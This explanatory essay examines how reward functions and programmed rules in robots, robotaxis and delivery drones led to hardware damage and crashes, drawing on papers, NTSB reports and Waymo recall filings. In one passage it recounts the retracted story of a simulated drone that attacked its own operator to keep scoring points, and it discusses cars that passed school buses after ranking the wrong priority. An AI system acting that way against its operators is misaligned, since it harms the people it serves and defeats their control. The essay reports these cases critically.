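If the penalty counts only torque above 5 newton-metres, it substantially affects running. A robot running at 0.57 metres per second earns 0.057 points per step for forward speed, and a peak 5.7 newton-metres over the threshold cancels that. The penalty barely affects kicking, because a peak 20 newton-metres over the threshold deducts only 0.2 points, which the robot recovers if the harder kick raises its chance of scoring by 0.02 percentage points. The penalty can still favour the gentler of two equally good kicks.

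The robots also learned to lean forward, which made them faster but often made them fall on their fronts on hardware. Haarnoja and colleagues added a reward for staying upright. The reward is at its maximum up to a tilt of 0.2 radians (11.5 degrees) and falls to zero at 0.4 radians.

With both terms, the robots rarely broke knee gears. The paper doesn't report how many gears broke before or after. The team also changed the hardware by fitting bumpers to the torso, replacing forearms that snagged on the robot's cables, and modifying the hip joints to prevent fatigue breakages. Even so, the hips worked loose and the robots needed regular maintenance. The published reward has no term for load on the hips.

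### A gear that broke despite an impact penalty

*Learning Impact-Rich Rotational Maneuvers via Centroidal Velocity Rewards and Sim-to-Real Techniques* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-legged robot at the Korean university KAIST that was trained to do front flips. The robot weighs 12.45 kilograms and has a knee, an ankle and a flat foot. Its main reward was for the rotation speed of the whole body in mid-air, and the reward also discouraged hard impacts. Even so, under one policy the real robot completed a flip, then fractured its ankle's sun gear, the central gear of the transmission, when it landed the second. It later completed a series of front flips successfully.

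The existing term for impacts was

$$r=0.20\,e^{-100\lVert\lambda\rVert^2}$$

where $\lambda$ is the contact impulse, which is force multiplied by time. Kang and colleagues explain that two motors drive the ankle through a linkage, which can redistribute the force of a landing, so a smaller impulse at the foot doesn't guarantee a smaller load on the gears. The formula has another weakness. The reward is 0.2 points for no impulse and about 0.00002 for an impulse of 0.3. After that there is almost nothing left to lose, so a much harder landing scores nearly the same.

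The new term estimates the load on the transmission itself:

$$\tau_{\text{load}}=\text{average over one control step of}\;\left|\sum_{\text{contacts}}\frac{J^{T}\lambda}{\Delta t}\right|$$

$J$ is a matrix that converts a force at the foot into torques at the joints, and $\Delta t$ is the length of a simulation step. The score for this load falls slowly as the load rises to a limit of 30 newton-metres, and steeply beyond it. Before weighting, the score is about 5.6 at a load of 25, −20 at 35 and −67 at 40.

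Kang and colleagues worried that the policy would still accept an occasional overload because an impact is so brief. They therefore also gave the training episode a 50 per cent chance of ending whenever the load passed a critical level. Ending it every time would have limited what the robot could learn early in training.

The new policy landed on one corner of the foot and rolled onto the rest, which spread the impact over a longer time. The estimated peak torque on the gear fell from about 21 to 17 newton-metres, and the robot completed eight flips without breaking. After only eight flips, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 30 per cent per flip, so the lower torque and the different landing are better evidence that the term helped.

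### Hot necks and hot legs

Disney's robot version of Olaf, the snowman from *Frozen*, has a heavy head on a thin neck inside a warm costume. Müller, Knoop and colleagues (2025) report in *Olaf* that the robot's neck motors often overheated in early experiments. They tested policies with and without a temperature term on the same motion, in which Olaf looks up and slowly turns his head. Without the term, one neck motor reached 100 °C within 40 seconds, and the team stopped the test to prevent damage.

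Olaf kept his head up because the torque penalty was far too small to make him lower it. Under the published weights, the robot loses 0.4 points per step for letting one neck joint droop by 0.1 radians, but only 0.009 for holding a torque of 3 newton-metres.

To add a cost for heat, Müller and colleagues first needed a simulator that computes temperature. They fitted a simple model to 20 minutes of recorded data:

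$$\dot T=-0.038\,(T-43.94)+0.377\,\tau^2$$

$T$ is the motor's temperature in °C, $\dot T$ is its rate of change per second and $\tau$ is the torque. On a separate ten-minute test, the model's average error was 1.87 °C. The penalty for each neck motor is

$$p=2.0\,\max\left(\dot T-0.312\,(80-T),\;0\right)$$

The motor can heat up quickly without penalty while it is well below 80 °C, more slowly as it gets closer, and not at all once it reaches 80. In the fitted model, the penalty begins at a torque of 3.3 newton-metres at 70 °C, 1.9 at 80 °C and zero at 85 °C. Holding 3 newton-metres therefore incurs no penalty at 70 °C but about 4 points per step at 80 °C, ten times the penalty for the droop.

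On the real robot, the policy moved the head closer to level as the motor approached its limit. After an hour of the same motion, the motor averaged 77.3 °C and the joints were off target by an average of 0.14 radians, or about 8 degrees. This evidence is unusually good because the team compared the two rewards on the same hardware and motion.

Walking robots can also overheat their leg motors. *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot* (Qian, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested a four-legged Unitree A1 carrying 3 kilograms. With an ordinary policy, the robot triggered its overheat protection and stopped after about 7 minutes. With a policy that took motor temperatures as an input and was penalized for exceeding the temperature limit, it walked for over 27 minutes and followed commands about as well. The protection worked in the first test, so the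 harm was an interrupted walk, though stopping on a staircase may do more damage.

Engineers don't always have to retrain a walking policy to add a penalty for motor heat. *Learning to Balance Motor Thermal Safety and Quadrupedal Locomotion Performance* (2026) keeps a finished walking policy fixed and trains a second policy to adjust its commands. The temperature penalty is almost zero while the motors are cool.

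### Stamping and noise

Olaf's footsteps were also too loud for a snowman character. Müller and colleagues added a penalty on sudden changes in each foot's vertical speed, and the average sound level over a five-minute run fell by 13.5 decibels, a reduction in sound power of about 95 per cent. They capped the penalty because the simulator sometimes produces huge changes in speed on contact, which can disrupt learning. Once the penalty reaches the cap, a harder impact doesn't increase it. The researchers expect gentler steps to reduce wear too, but they didn't measure it.

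Other teams penalise the force on the feet, and how well this works depends heavily on the formula. *Understanding Expectations for a Robotic Guide Dog for Visually Impaired People* (2025) describes a robot whose reward includes a plain sum of the foot forces, intended to make it quieter. But when a robot walks steadily on level ground, the vertical forces on its feet must add up, on average, to its weight. A plain sum of vertical forces therefore hardly distinguishes soft steps from stamping.

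*QuietWalk* (2026) squares the forces instead:

$$r=-\alpha\left(f_L^2+f_R^2\right)$$

where $f_L$ and $f_R$ are the vertical forces on the left and right feet. Squaring makes a short, hard impact cost more than a long, gentle one. It also makes walking itself expensive, because a humanoid standing on one foot has twice the sum of squares that it has on two. A large $\alpha$ from the start could teach the robot never to lift a foot. The *QuietWalk* team began with a small $\alpha$ and raised it once the robot could walk.

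A penalty in training may not be enough to make a robot step softly if it can't sense its own footsteps. *TactileStep* (2026) put pressure sensors in the soles of a real humanoid. The robot landed more softly and quietly than it did with a baseline policy, and force fell most clearly when it stepped onto and off platforms. A version without live pressure readings often beat the baseline too, but was noisier than the full system.

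### Force on people

Standards for collaborative robots, which share a workspace with people, limit how hard a robot may press on each part of a person's body. The best-known limits come from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification that ISO has since incorporated into its industrial-robot standard, ISO 10218-2. The limits are meant to prevent pain, so they are well below the forces that cause serious injury.

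| Part of the body | Limit on sustained force |
|---|---|
| Face | 65 N |
| Abdomen | 110 N |
| Skull, forehead and lower leg | 130 N |
| Chest, hands and fingers | 140 N |
| Thigh and knee | 220 N |

The specification doubles the limits for brief impacts from which the person can recoil, except for impacts to the head. It also limits pressure, because a sharp edge can hurt someone even at a low force.

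To turn a force limit into a speed limit, the specification treats the person as a mass on a spring:

$$F=v\sqrt{\mu k},\qquad \frac1\mu=\frac1{m_{\text{person}}}+\frac1{m_{\text{robot}}}$$

Here $v$ is the speed of impact and $k$ is the stiffness of the body part. For the chest, the specification gives a mass of 40 kilograms and a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre. A 35-kilogram humanoid that walked into someone's chest at 1 metre per second would exert about 680 newtons, compared with a limit of 280 newtons for a brief impact. To stay within the limit, it could walk no faster than about 0.4 metres per second. This is a rough estimate, since the formula is meant for robot arms and the humanoid might bend or have padding.

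None of the walking-robot rewards described here uses these limits. Sun and colleagues penalize contact above 1 newton, which is far below the limit for any part of the human body, but the penalty doesn't grow with the force. *Learning Versatile Humanoid Manipulation with Touch Dreaming* (2026), which trains a humanoid to handle objects, also deducts a fixed amount for each listed body part whose contact force passes a threshold. The published foot-force thresholds, 350 to 700 newtons, are meant for the robot's own legs and footsteps, and all exceed the highest sustained limit for a person.

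An engineer could write the limits into a reward as

$$c=\sum_b\max\left(0,\;\frac{F_b}{F_b^{\max}}-1\right)$$

where $F_b$ is the force on part $b$ of a person's body and $F_b^{\max}$ is the limit for that part. The simulator would need models of people, and the robot would need some way to tell a person from a table. Engineers can also limit force outside the reward, with padding, weaker motors or a speed limit near people. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that research has been slow to adopt the main safety standards.

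### The lawsuit against Figure AI

Force on people is also at issue in a lawsuit against Figure AI, a Californian maker of humanoid robots. Robert Gruendel, its former head of product safety, sued in a US federal court in November 2025, alleging that the company dismissed him for raising safety concerns. According to his complaint, impact tests on the Figure 02 robot measured forces twenty times the threshold of pain, which he estimated were more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. He also alleges that a malfunctioning robot cut a gash about 6 millimetres deep in a steel refrigerator door.

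Figure told CNBC that it had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and that his allegations were falsehoods it would discredit in court. The summary of Modern Robotics' *Leader spotlight* (2026), a profile of Figure's founder dated 6 December 2026, lists the safety lawsuit among its topics but mentions no verdict or settlement, which is only weak evidence that the case is still open.

These allegations don't amount to a documented case. Even if a court accepted every measurement of how hard the robot can hit, the tests wouldn't show what its software was minimising at the time or whether a cost term was missing.

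### Which reports count as documented cases

Papers normally give the final reward, after the team has fixed it. To work out the reward that failed, a reader has to remove the added terms and assume that the team changed nothing else.

| Case | The reward that failed | Result on the physical robot | Quality of the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olaf's neck | Published, with and without the heat term | 100 °C, test stopped | Strongest, though a near miss |
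| KAIST hopper | Most terms published, some weights missing | Fractured gear | Strong |
| MonoRace accelerometer | Published for M17 | Two crashes | Strong, but a perception fault |
| Soccer robots | Inferred from the final table | Broken gears and falls | Good, without counts |
| MonoRace motors | Early weights not published | Overheated motors | Good on behaviour, weaker on the signal |

Some other reports describe a risk but no physical failure. In *Learning to Walk in Costume* (2025), removing the foot-height or stumbling term from a humanoid's reward produced faster steps with dangerous spikes in impact force. The paper describes these as a potential risk to hardware but reports no damage. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) mentions earlier training attempts in which a four-legged robot reached its joint limits and scraped its calves on the ground when walking backwards. The team added penalties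 for both problems but doesn't say that either occurred on a real robot.

A popular story about a robot vacuum comes from a 2018 Twitter post, in which its owner described rewarding it for speed and penalising it for triggering its bumper sensors. It supposedly learned to drive backwards because it had no bumpers at the back. This is plausible, since a penalty can only count the contacts that a sensor or simulator registers, but nobody can check the reward or the behaviour from a short post.

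The story of a military drone that attacked its operator was a thought experiment, according to Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force colonel who told it. At a London conference in May 2023, he described a simulation in which a drone earned points for destroying missile sites. He said the drone killed the operator who kept forbidding it to attack and, when trained not to do that, destroyed the communication tower instead. Hamilton later said he had misspoken, and the Air Force denied having run any such simulation.

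### How publication shapes the record

In most of these cases, the robot fails, the team changes something and the robot then works. That is partly because a team whose robot keeps breaking has less to write about, so the published record probably makes added reward terms look more effective than they are. It also overrepresents repairs to the reward, because a team that just fits a stronger gear has no new training method to report.

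Quick failures are also easier to publish. Olaf's neck overheated in under a minute, and the hopper's gear broke on the second flip. Showing that a reward causes wear in a hip joint takes much longer, and other causes, such as falls and poor assembly, are harder to rule out. Haarnoja and colleagues mention the loose hips as a maintenance problem but don't connect them to any particular behaviour.

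The published cases show that several kinds of robot have damaged themselves under rewards that competent teams designed. They can't show how often this happens, or whether it happens more often to drones than to humanoids, because companies have less reason than universities to describe broken prototypes.

### Is this just ordinary engineering?

An engineer could reply that these failures are unsurprising, because prototypes break and the team then finds out why and corrects the design. Kyle Morgenstein, who trains legged robots at the University of Texas at Austin, takes roughly this view of rewards. In a webinar on getting trained policies to work on hardware, he called reward tuning an art, not a science, and said he had arrived at his preferred reward terms mostly by trial and error.

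For damage to the robot itself, I think the reply has to be mostly right.

A broken knee gear is cheap and easy to notice, and the soccer team could find the cause and test a remedy. Several of the best repairs, such as MonoRace's estimator and the soccer robots' bumpers, were made outside the reward function.

Each new term is another proxy, so it may not prevent damage. The hopper's gear broke despite a penalty for impacts, and Olaf's neck overheated despite one for torque. A penalty may also have little effect if the team stops training as soon as the robot succeeds at its task. Morgenstein says that policies learn the large task rewards first, and advises training for two to five times longer than seems necessary so that the small penalties can smooth the motion.

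Repairing the reward after each failure also works badly when harm builds up slowly, because the team may have trained many newer policies by the time a hip joint wears out. This approach is unacceptable when the first failure could injure someone. Collaborative-robot standards already limit the force a robot may apply to people, so engineers can design and test against those limits without waiting for an injury.

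## Accident investigations of vehicles that followed their programmed priorities

Official investigators can often read a vehicle's logs, which record what its software detected, what it predicted and which rule it applied. They rarely publish a weighted sum of costs. In two well-documented car crashes, the engineers had written their priorities as fixed rules, such as a cap on how abruptly the car could brake or an instruction to leave the traffic lane after a collision. Both cars followed their rules, but in one crash the braking cap prevented a gentler impact, and in the other the car dragged an injured woman along the road as it left the lane.

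### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 running Uber's experimental self-driving software hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. The timeline below comes from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

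| Seconds before impact | Speed | Label for the woman | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 71 km/h | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | 72 km/h | Unknown object | Stays still | None |
| 4.2 | 72 km/h | Vehicle | Stays still | None |
| 3.9 | 72 km/h | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 km/h | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between the two | None |
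| 2.6 | 72 km/h | Bicycle | Stays still | None |
| 2.5 | 72 km/h | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | 70 km/h | Unknown object | Stays still, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 70 km/h | Bicycle | In the car's path | Suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 65 km/h | Bicycle | In the car's path | Sounds an alarm, plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | 63 km/h | No change | No change | Operator turns the wheel |

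Each time the software changed its label for the woman, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it couldn't detect that she was moving across the road. It could predict that someone would cross away from a crosswalk only if it had consistently labelled them as a pedestrian, which it never did here. The car slowed slightly before the emergency for a right turn at the next junction.

### Three rules about braking

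Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency when avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 m/s² or a jerk above 5 m/s³. It then held off braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression. Uber told the NTSB it was worried about false alarms, in which the car would make a violent manoeuvre to avoid a hazard that didn't exist. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and look for another path, and the operator time to take over, but the car didn't alert the operator when the delay began.

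The same two figures also capped the car's braking. Local police calculated that the car could brake at about 9 m/s² on that stretch of road. The NTSB gives no separate reason for the caps, although it describes software that tried to keep the car's movement smooth. The jerk cap looks like a strict comfort limit, since it is lower than the 8.37 m/s³ that nuPlan accepts as comfortable. At 5 m/s³, braking takes 1.4 seconds to build from zero to 7 m/s², but the car had only 1.2 seconds left.

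The last rule covered collisions that the car could no longer prevent. When the delay ended, the car braked as hard as the caps allowed if that would still avoid the collision. Otherwise it sounded a warning and slowed gradually. It never braked hard just to make an impact less severe. The NTSB doesn't give the reason, but it may again have been false alarms, since a phantom object can appear suddenly and close to the car, where a collision already looks unavoidable.

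Needless braking can cause crashes. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB doesn't say whether false alarms caused any of these.

The rules also worked badly together. A hazard counted as an emergency only if avoiding it required more braking than the caps allowed. After a one-second delay without braking, avoiding an obstacle still in the way required even more. The car could therefore brake hard only if the situation had changed during the delay, for example because the person had moved or the alarm had been false. If a real pedestrian stayed in the lane, the car almost inevitably began the gradual slowdown.

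When the software detected the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact. A rough calculation that ignores brake lag suggests that if the car had braked immediately within Uber's caps, it would have hit the woman at about 50 km/h instead of 63. With the jerk cap of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted later, the same calculation gives about 35 km/h, at which the car would have had less than a third of its actual energy at impact. The rule gave no value to either reduction because, like the contact counts in the reward tables, it distinguished only between collision and no collision.

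### The late detection and the distracted operator

These rules mattered only because the software recognised the danger so late. Uber later simulated the crash with newer software. It labelled the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact, began braking about half a second later and avoided her. Although the test was not independent, it supports treating perception and prediction as the first failure. The braking rules then determined how fast the car was going when it hit her.

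The operator was streaming a video on her phone. She looked down about 6 seconds before the impact and looked up again 1 second before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped in time, and it named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor oversight of its operators. All three braking rules depended on her as the backup, yet the only alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to react. Uber had reduced the crew from two to one the previous autumn.

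The Volvo also had a factory-fitted emergency braking system. It was off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars shared frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with this system switched on. In 17, the car avoided her without having to stop, because it slowed enough for her to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 16 km/h. It started braking 1.4 seconds before the original impact, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software detected the emergency. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so its results are optimistic, but in track tests by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, the standard car also either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or hit it much more slowly.

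Uber removed the delay, allowed hard braking to soften an unavoidable impact and raised the jerk cap to 20 m/s³. It also kept Volvo's braking system on, made the software remember an object's past positions when the object's label changed, and put a second person back in the car. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 40 km/h, so this doesn't show whether they would have increased at 72 km/h.

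There is strong evidence that these rules made the impact faster. The logs show that the software suppressed the braking, and the NTSB concluded that not braking for unavoidable crashes made testing on public roads more dangerous. It is less certain that the rules caused the woman's death, because nobody can know whether she would have survived a slower impact.

### Cruise's pull-over in San Francisco

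On 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal. The impact threw her in front of an empty robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her at 30 km/h, ran over her and stopped. It then pulled over with her trapped underneath.

Cruise commissioned an investigation from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, whose report included a technical report by the engineering consultancy Exponent. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timelines scattered through both reports.

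| Seconds after impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | The front bumper hits the woman; the software registers a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over |
| 3.8 | The left front wheel spins because her body is resisting the car's movement |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect and see that the car is already pulling over |
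| 5.8 | The wheel slip triggers a fault mode that slows the car |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good, after dragging her about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h |

The software assessed the impact partly using tracking data from just beforehand. It had last correctly labelled the woman as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before impact, and had tracked her only intermittently. She was also so close that the car's body hid much of her from the lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports Exponent's finding that the software misidentified the woman's location, the part of the car that hit her and the car's own location. Without these three errors, the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed there.

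Pulling over after a minor collision usually makes sense. A car standing in a traffic lane may cause a second crash, block an ambulance or leave its passengers to get out among moving vehicles. Cruise had already clashed with San Francisco over robotaxis that held up traffic and emergency crews. Engineers call the stable stop at the end of such a manoeuvre a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that the name is too strong, because the standard that defines it requires a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not necessarily the option with the least risk.

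The label "side impact" stood in for the much more important judgment that nobody was in front of the car or underneath it. Moving also had little benefit, since the car was already in the lane next to the kerb. The acceptable risk depends on how bad dragging someone is compared with blocking the lane. If it is 10,000 times as bad as blocking the lane for a minute, moving is worthwhile only when the chance that someone is trapped is below 1 in 10,000. The published record doesn't show that Cruise's software made any such comparison. A side camera had the woman's feet and lower legs in view throughout, and the software briefly detected them but didn't classify or track them.

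Cruise's car moved again after a twentieth of a second, much less than the second that Uber's car waited before braking. A pause of a few seconds would have done little harm and given the remote staff time to connect. Koopman argues that the car should have needed the staff's permission to move, because its recent data suggested that it had probably struck a pedestrian and then lost track of her. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and investigated before driving on.

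Even when the car finally stopped, it was responding to a slipping wheel, not to the woman. Without that fault, it might have continued for up to 30 metres.

The car had also made mistakes before the impact. It could have avoided hitting her by braking as soon as she entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact, but it didn't send a braking command until 0.25 seconds before. The delay came from slow detection and prediction, and does not show that the software had put progress ahead of her safety. One cautious rule did work: the car braked for an unidentified object on the assumption that it might be a person, whereas Uber's software had assumed that unidentified objects would stay still.

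The investigation has limits. Quinn Emanuel's clients were Cruise and GM, and its report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, mainly examines what the company told officials and does not assess the cars' safety. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) noted that it documents Cruise's internal discussions at length but omits GM's. The public version of Exponent's report is redacted. Still, the timeline comes largely from the car's data and damages the company that paid for it, so there is little reason to doubt the sequence of events.

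California suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, accusing the company of failing to disclose the dragging. In November, Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles. According to Cruise's description of the defect, quoted in a document from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, the car could pull over instead of staying put "when a pullover is not the desired post-collision response".

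This is the stronger of the two car cases because the programmed manoeuvre itself dragged the woman, with no operator or other driver involved at that point. The manoeuvre started with a perception error, and a correct label would have kept the car still. But the rule also let the car act on an uncertain label within a fraction of a second, when waiting would have done little harm. The record doesn't show which injuries the dragging caused and which the two impacts had already caused.

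### Amazon drones that "landed" in mid-air

On 16 December 2024, two of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones crashed within minutes of each other at a test range in Pendleton, Oregon, injuring nobody. Each was coming back to land when it cut the power to its six propellers, one at a height of 66 metres and the other at 56 metres.

Faulty lidar readings caused the software to register a landing and shut off the motors, according to Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a Bloomberg report based partly on NTSB documents. RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30* gives the NTSB's probable cause as an incorrect altitude indication from a recent software update. The accounts conflict on the weather. Bloomberg reported that the update had made the sensors more prone to errors in rain, but FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*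 notes that the NTSB's final report recorded no rain in the area that day.

Stopping the propellers after landing protects people nearby, especially on the MK30, whose propellers are more exposed than those of the previous model. The software used the altitude reading to determine whether the drone had landed. If the reading wrongly indicates that a drone on the ground is still flying, the propellers run a little longer than necessary. If it wrongly indicates that a flying drone has landed, the propellers stop and the drone is destroyed in the fall. At its maximum weight of 37 kilograms, a drone falling from 66 metres gains about 24,000 joules of kinetic energy, more than 60 times that of the MonoRace drone at top speed.

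The previous model, the MK27, had two metal prongs underneath that pressed in when it touched the ground. People familiar with the design told Bloomberg that its software registered a landing only if at least two of its three sensors, the lidar and the two prongs, indicated one. Under that rule, a bad lidar reading alone couldn't have stopped the motors. Amazon called the reporting misleading and said it had found other ways to replicate what the prongs did. In March 2025 the US aviation regulator approved changes to the newer drone's altitude sensing, and Amazon says the drone now uses several inputs so that one wrong lidar reading can't cause a crash.

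The proxy is strongly linked to the crashes, but the crashes offer little guidance on how to weigh costs. The software had classified the drone as landed, so it had no trade-off to make. The engineers' mistake was to let the drone take an irreversible step on such weak evidence.

### Other drone crashes

An Amazon MK30 delivery drone may have been following its programmed priorities before it crashed in a test at Pendleton in February 2025. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025), Amazon had deliberately placed a cart in the delivery area, and an employee flew another drone above the MK30 as it hovered. The MK30 detected the other drone, descended and hit the cart. It came to rest, then took off again without a command, began to oscillate and crashed. It looks as if a rule for avoiding aircraft overrode the one for avoiding obstacles on the ground. But the NTSB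 doesn't say how the software ranked the two dangers, or whether the MK30 had detected the cart. If it hadn't, the two rules didn't conflict.

Two more MK30s flew into the same construction crane in Tolleson, Arizona, on 1 October 2025. A copy of the investigation record, NTSB Reports' *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N791PA* (2025), shows that ground crews scanned the area for obstacles at about 6:58 a.m., and the crane went up between 7:30 and 8:00. The first drone hit it at 9:49, and the second set out on its delivery about seven minutes later and hit it too. The early scan was a proxy for a clear route, but people carried it out. The record doesn't show what the drones' own sensors detected or which rule their software followed, so the crashes don't meet the standard for a documented case.

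Even less is public about the MK30 that hit an apartment building in Richardson, Texas, in early 2026. FLYING reported that the crash caused minor property damage and that Amazon was investigating internally. AeroXplorer's *Amazon Prime Air MK30 Drone Strikes Richardson Texas Apartment Building* reported that the NTSB had not opened a formal investigation. Unless Amazon publishes its findings, nobody outside the company can tell whether the drone misjudged its position, failed to detect the building or followed a rule that led it into the wall.

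## What robotaxi recall filings reveal

Robotaxi companies keep their planners' weights private, but US law makes them report safety defects publicly. Part 573 of the federal vehicle rules requires a manufacturer to send NHTSA the number of vehicles affected, a description of the defect, a chronology and the remedy. The reports from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, run to about four pages and contain no code, weights or logs. The form has a field for the cause, but Waymo entered "NR" (not reported) in 2024 and left the field blank in its later reports on school buses, floods and construction zones. Readers must infer the cause from the descriptions of the defect and the remedy.

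These reports are the company's own account, not the findings of an investigation. When NHTSA acknowledges one, it asks the company to check that the agency's summary matches the company's records. Waymo has good reason to word its reports carefully, but it is unlikely to have invented unflattering details, such as the admission that its cars ranked two dangers wrongly.

The alarming vehicle counts in recall filings mean little because they include every car running the software, and the reports usually describe only a handful of incidents. Waymo owns all the cars, so a recall normally means a software update.

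| Recall | Vehicles | What the cars did | Had the software recognised the hazard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24E-049, June 2024 | 672 | Hit a utility pole | It detected an object but gave it a low damage score |
| 25E084, December 2025 | 3,067 | Slowed or stopped for school buses, then passed them | Yes |
| 26E026, May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed for flood water, then drove on | Yes |
| 26E035, June 2026 | 3,871 | Entered freeway construction zones | No in Phoenix, unclear in the San Francisco Bay Area |
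| 26E086, November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes | Apparently not reliably |
| Manual traffic control, November 2026 | Apparently the same 4,488 | One car crashed after it lost sight of a traffic officer | At first |

### A pole with a low damage score

On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo car was pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley when it hit a wooden utility pole. The crash damaged the car but hurt nobody. In Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), the company lists four conditions that had to coincide:

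1. The pole, or a similar permanent object, stood within the road's boundaries, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface.
2. The perception system gave the object a low "damage score".
3. The object was in the car's intended path, for example because the car was pulling over beside it.
4. Nothing else near the pole would have made the car keep away.

Waymo doesn't define the damage score. It presumably estimates how bad it would be to hit an object, so that the car can drive over a plastic bag but not into a post. This score is more ambitious than the NAVSIM rule, which treats a traffic cone and a concrete barrier the same, but it also adds an estimate that the software can get wrong.

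This kind of error falls between a perception error and a bad cost function. Suppose steering around an object adds 2 points to a plan, and a pole that should have a damage score of 100 gets 0.5. The planner correctly picks the plan with fewer points and hits the pole. Multiplying every damage score by five would raise the pole's to 2.5 and make the car steer around it, but the car would also swerve for any plastic bag with a score of 0.5. Engineers would do better to correct the pole's score or add a rule that doesn't depend on it.

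Waymo did at least the latter by adding the missing road edges to its maps, which keep the car away from a pole whatever score the pole gets. It also changed how the software responds to poles, but didn't say whether it changed the score or added a separate rule. The first and last conditions suggest that the map and nearby objects had often kept a bad score from causing a crash. The affected software dated back to March 2022, and the report mentions only this one crash.

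The crash counts as a documented case because the record includes the signal, the behaviour and the damage. But it omits the pole's score and the threshold for avoiding an object, so nobody outside Waymo can tell how large the software's error was.

### Moving off in front of a school bus

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus while its red lights flash and its stop arm is out, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began to slow or stop for such buses and then drive past them.

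Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the recalled behavior to features that keep its cars from getting in the way of "priority vehicles", which include public and school buses. While yielding to a school bus, the software sometimes determined that the car might be impeding that bus or another priority vehicle. In Waymo's words, it then "reasoned that it should proceed" to clear the way.

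The features already existed, but the behaviour appeared only with a software release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. Waymo deployed that release widely in mid-September, and the first known incident came on 22 September, when a car slowed to 8 km/h for a bus and then passed it.

A simple inequality shows how an old priority can become dangerous when engineers change something else. Suppose the car moves off whenever

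$$pB>C$$

where $p$ is the estimated chance that it is blocking a priority vehicle, $B$ is the benefit of clearing the way and $C$ is the cost of passing an active school bus. Let $B$ be 10 and $C$ be 3. If the old prediction method puts $p$ at 0.05, the left side is 0.5 and the car stays put. If the new one puts it at 0.6, the left side is 6 and the car drives off. $B$ and $C$ haven't changed, and tests with the old method would have given no sign that $C$ was too small. Waymo hasn't published a formula of this kind, and its software may work quite differently, but its description fits the pattern.

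The cars therefore made two errors. They wrongly concluded that they were in the way, and they moved when even a car that was in the way should have stayed put. Waymo describes its remedy as a fix for the second error. The updated software no longer ranks moving out of the way above staying still for a bus with its lights flashing or its arm out. In the example, this means raising $C$ above 10, so that the car stays still whatever the value of $p$. Engineers could get the same result with a constraint.

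Waymo finished the update on 17 November 2025. It reported 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions, and stressed that the cars could still detect and avoid pedestrians while passing a bus. That offers some protection, but a car may have very little time to stop if a child steps out from behind the bus. Before deciding on a recall, Waymo's safety board also looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally.

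### Incidents after the fix

NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October 2025 in response to media reports, according to its *ODI Resume* (2025). On 6 November 2026 it moved to a recall query, which examines whether an earlier remedy worked. The query covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles. NHTSA said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo's update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

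That doesn't prove the update failed. The faulty release was in wide use for only about nine weeks, and NHTSA's count may cover a much longer period afterwards. If the update had halved the rate of incidents and the later period was three times as long, 60 per cent of the incidents would still have come after it. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that NHTSA has kept the total confidential, so outsiders can't calculate the rate. Still, a rule that really put the school bus first should have nearly eliminated this fault.

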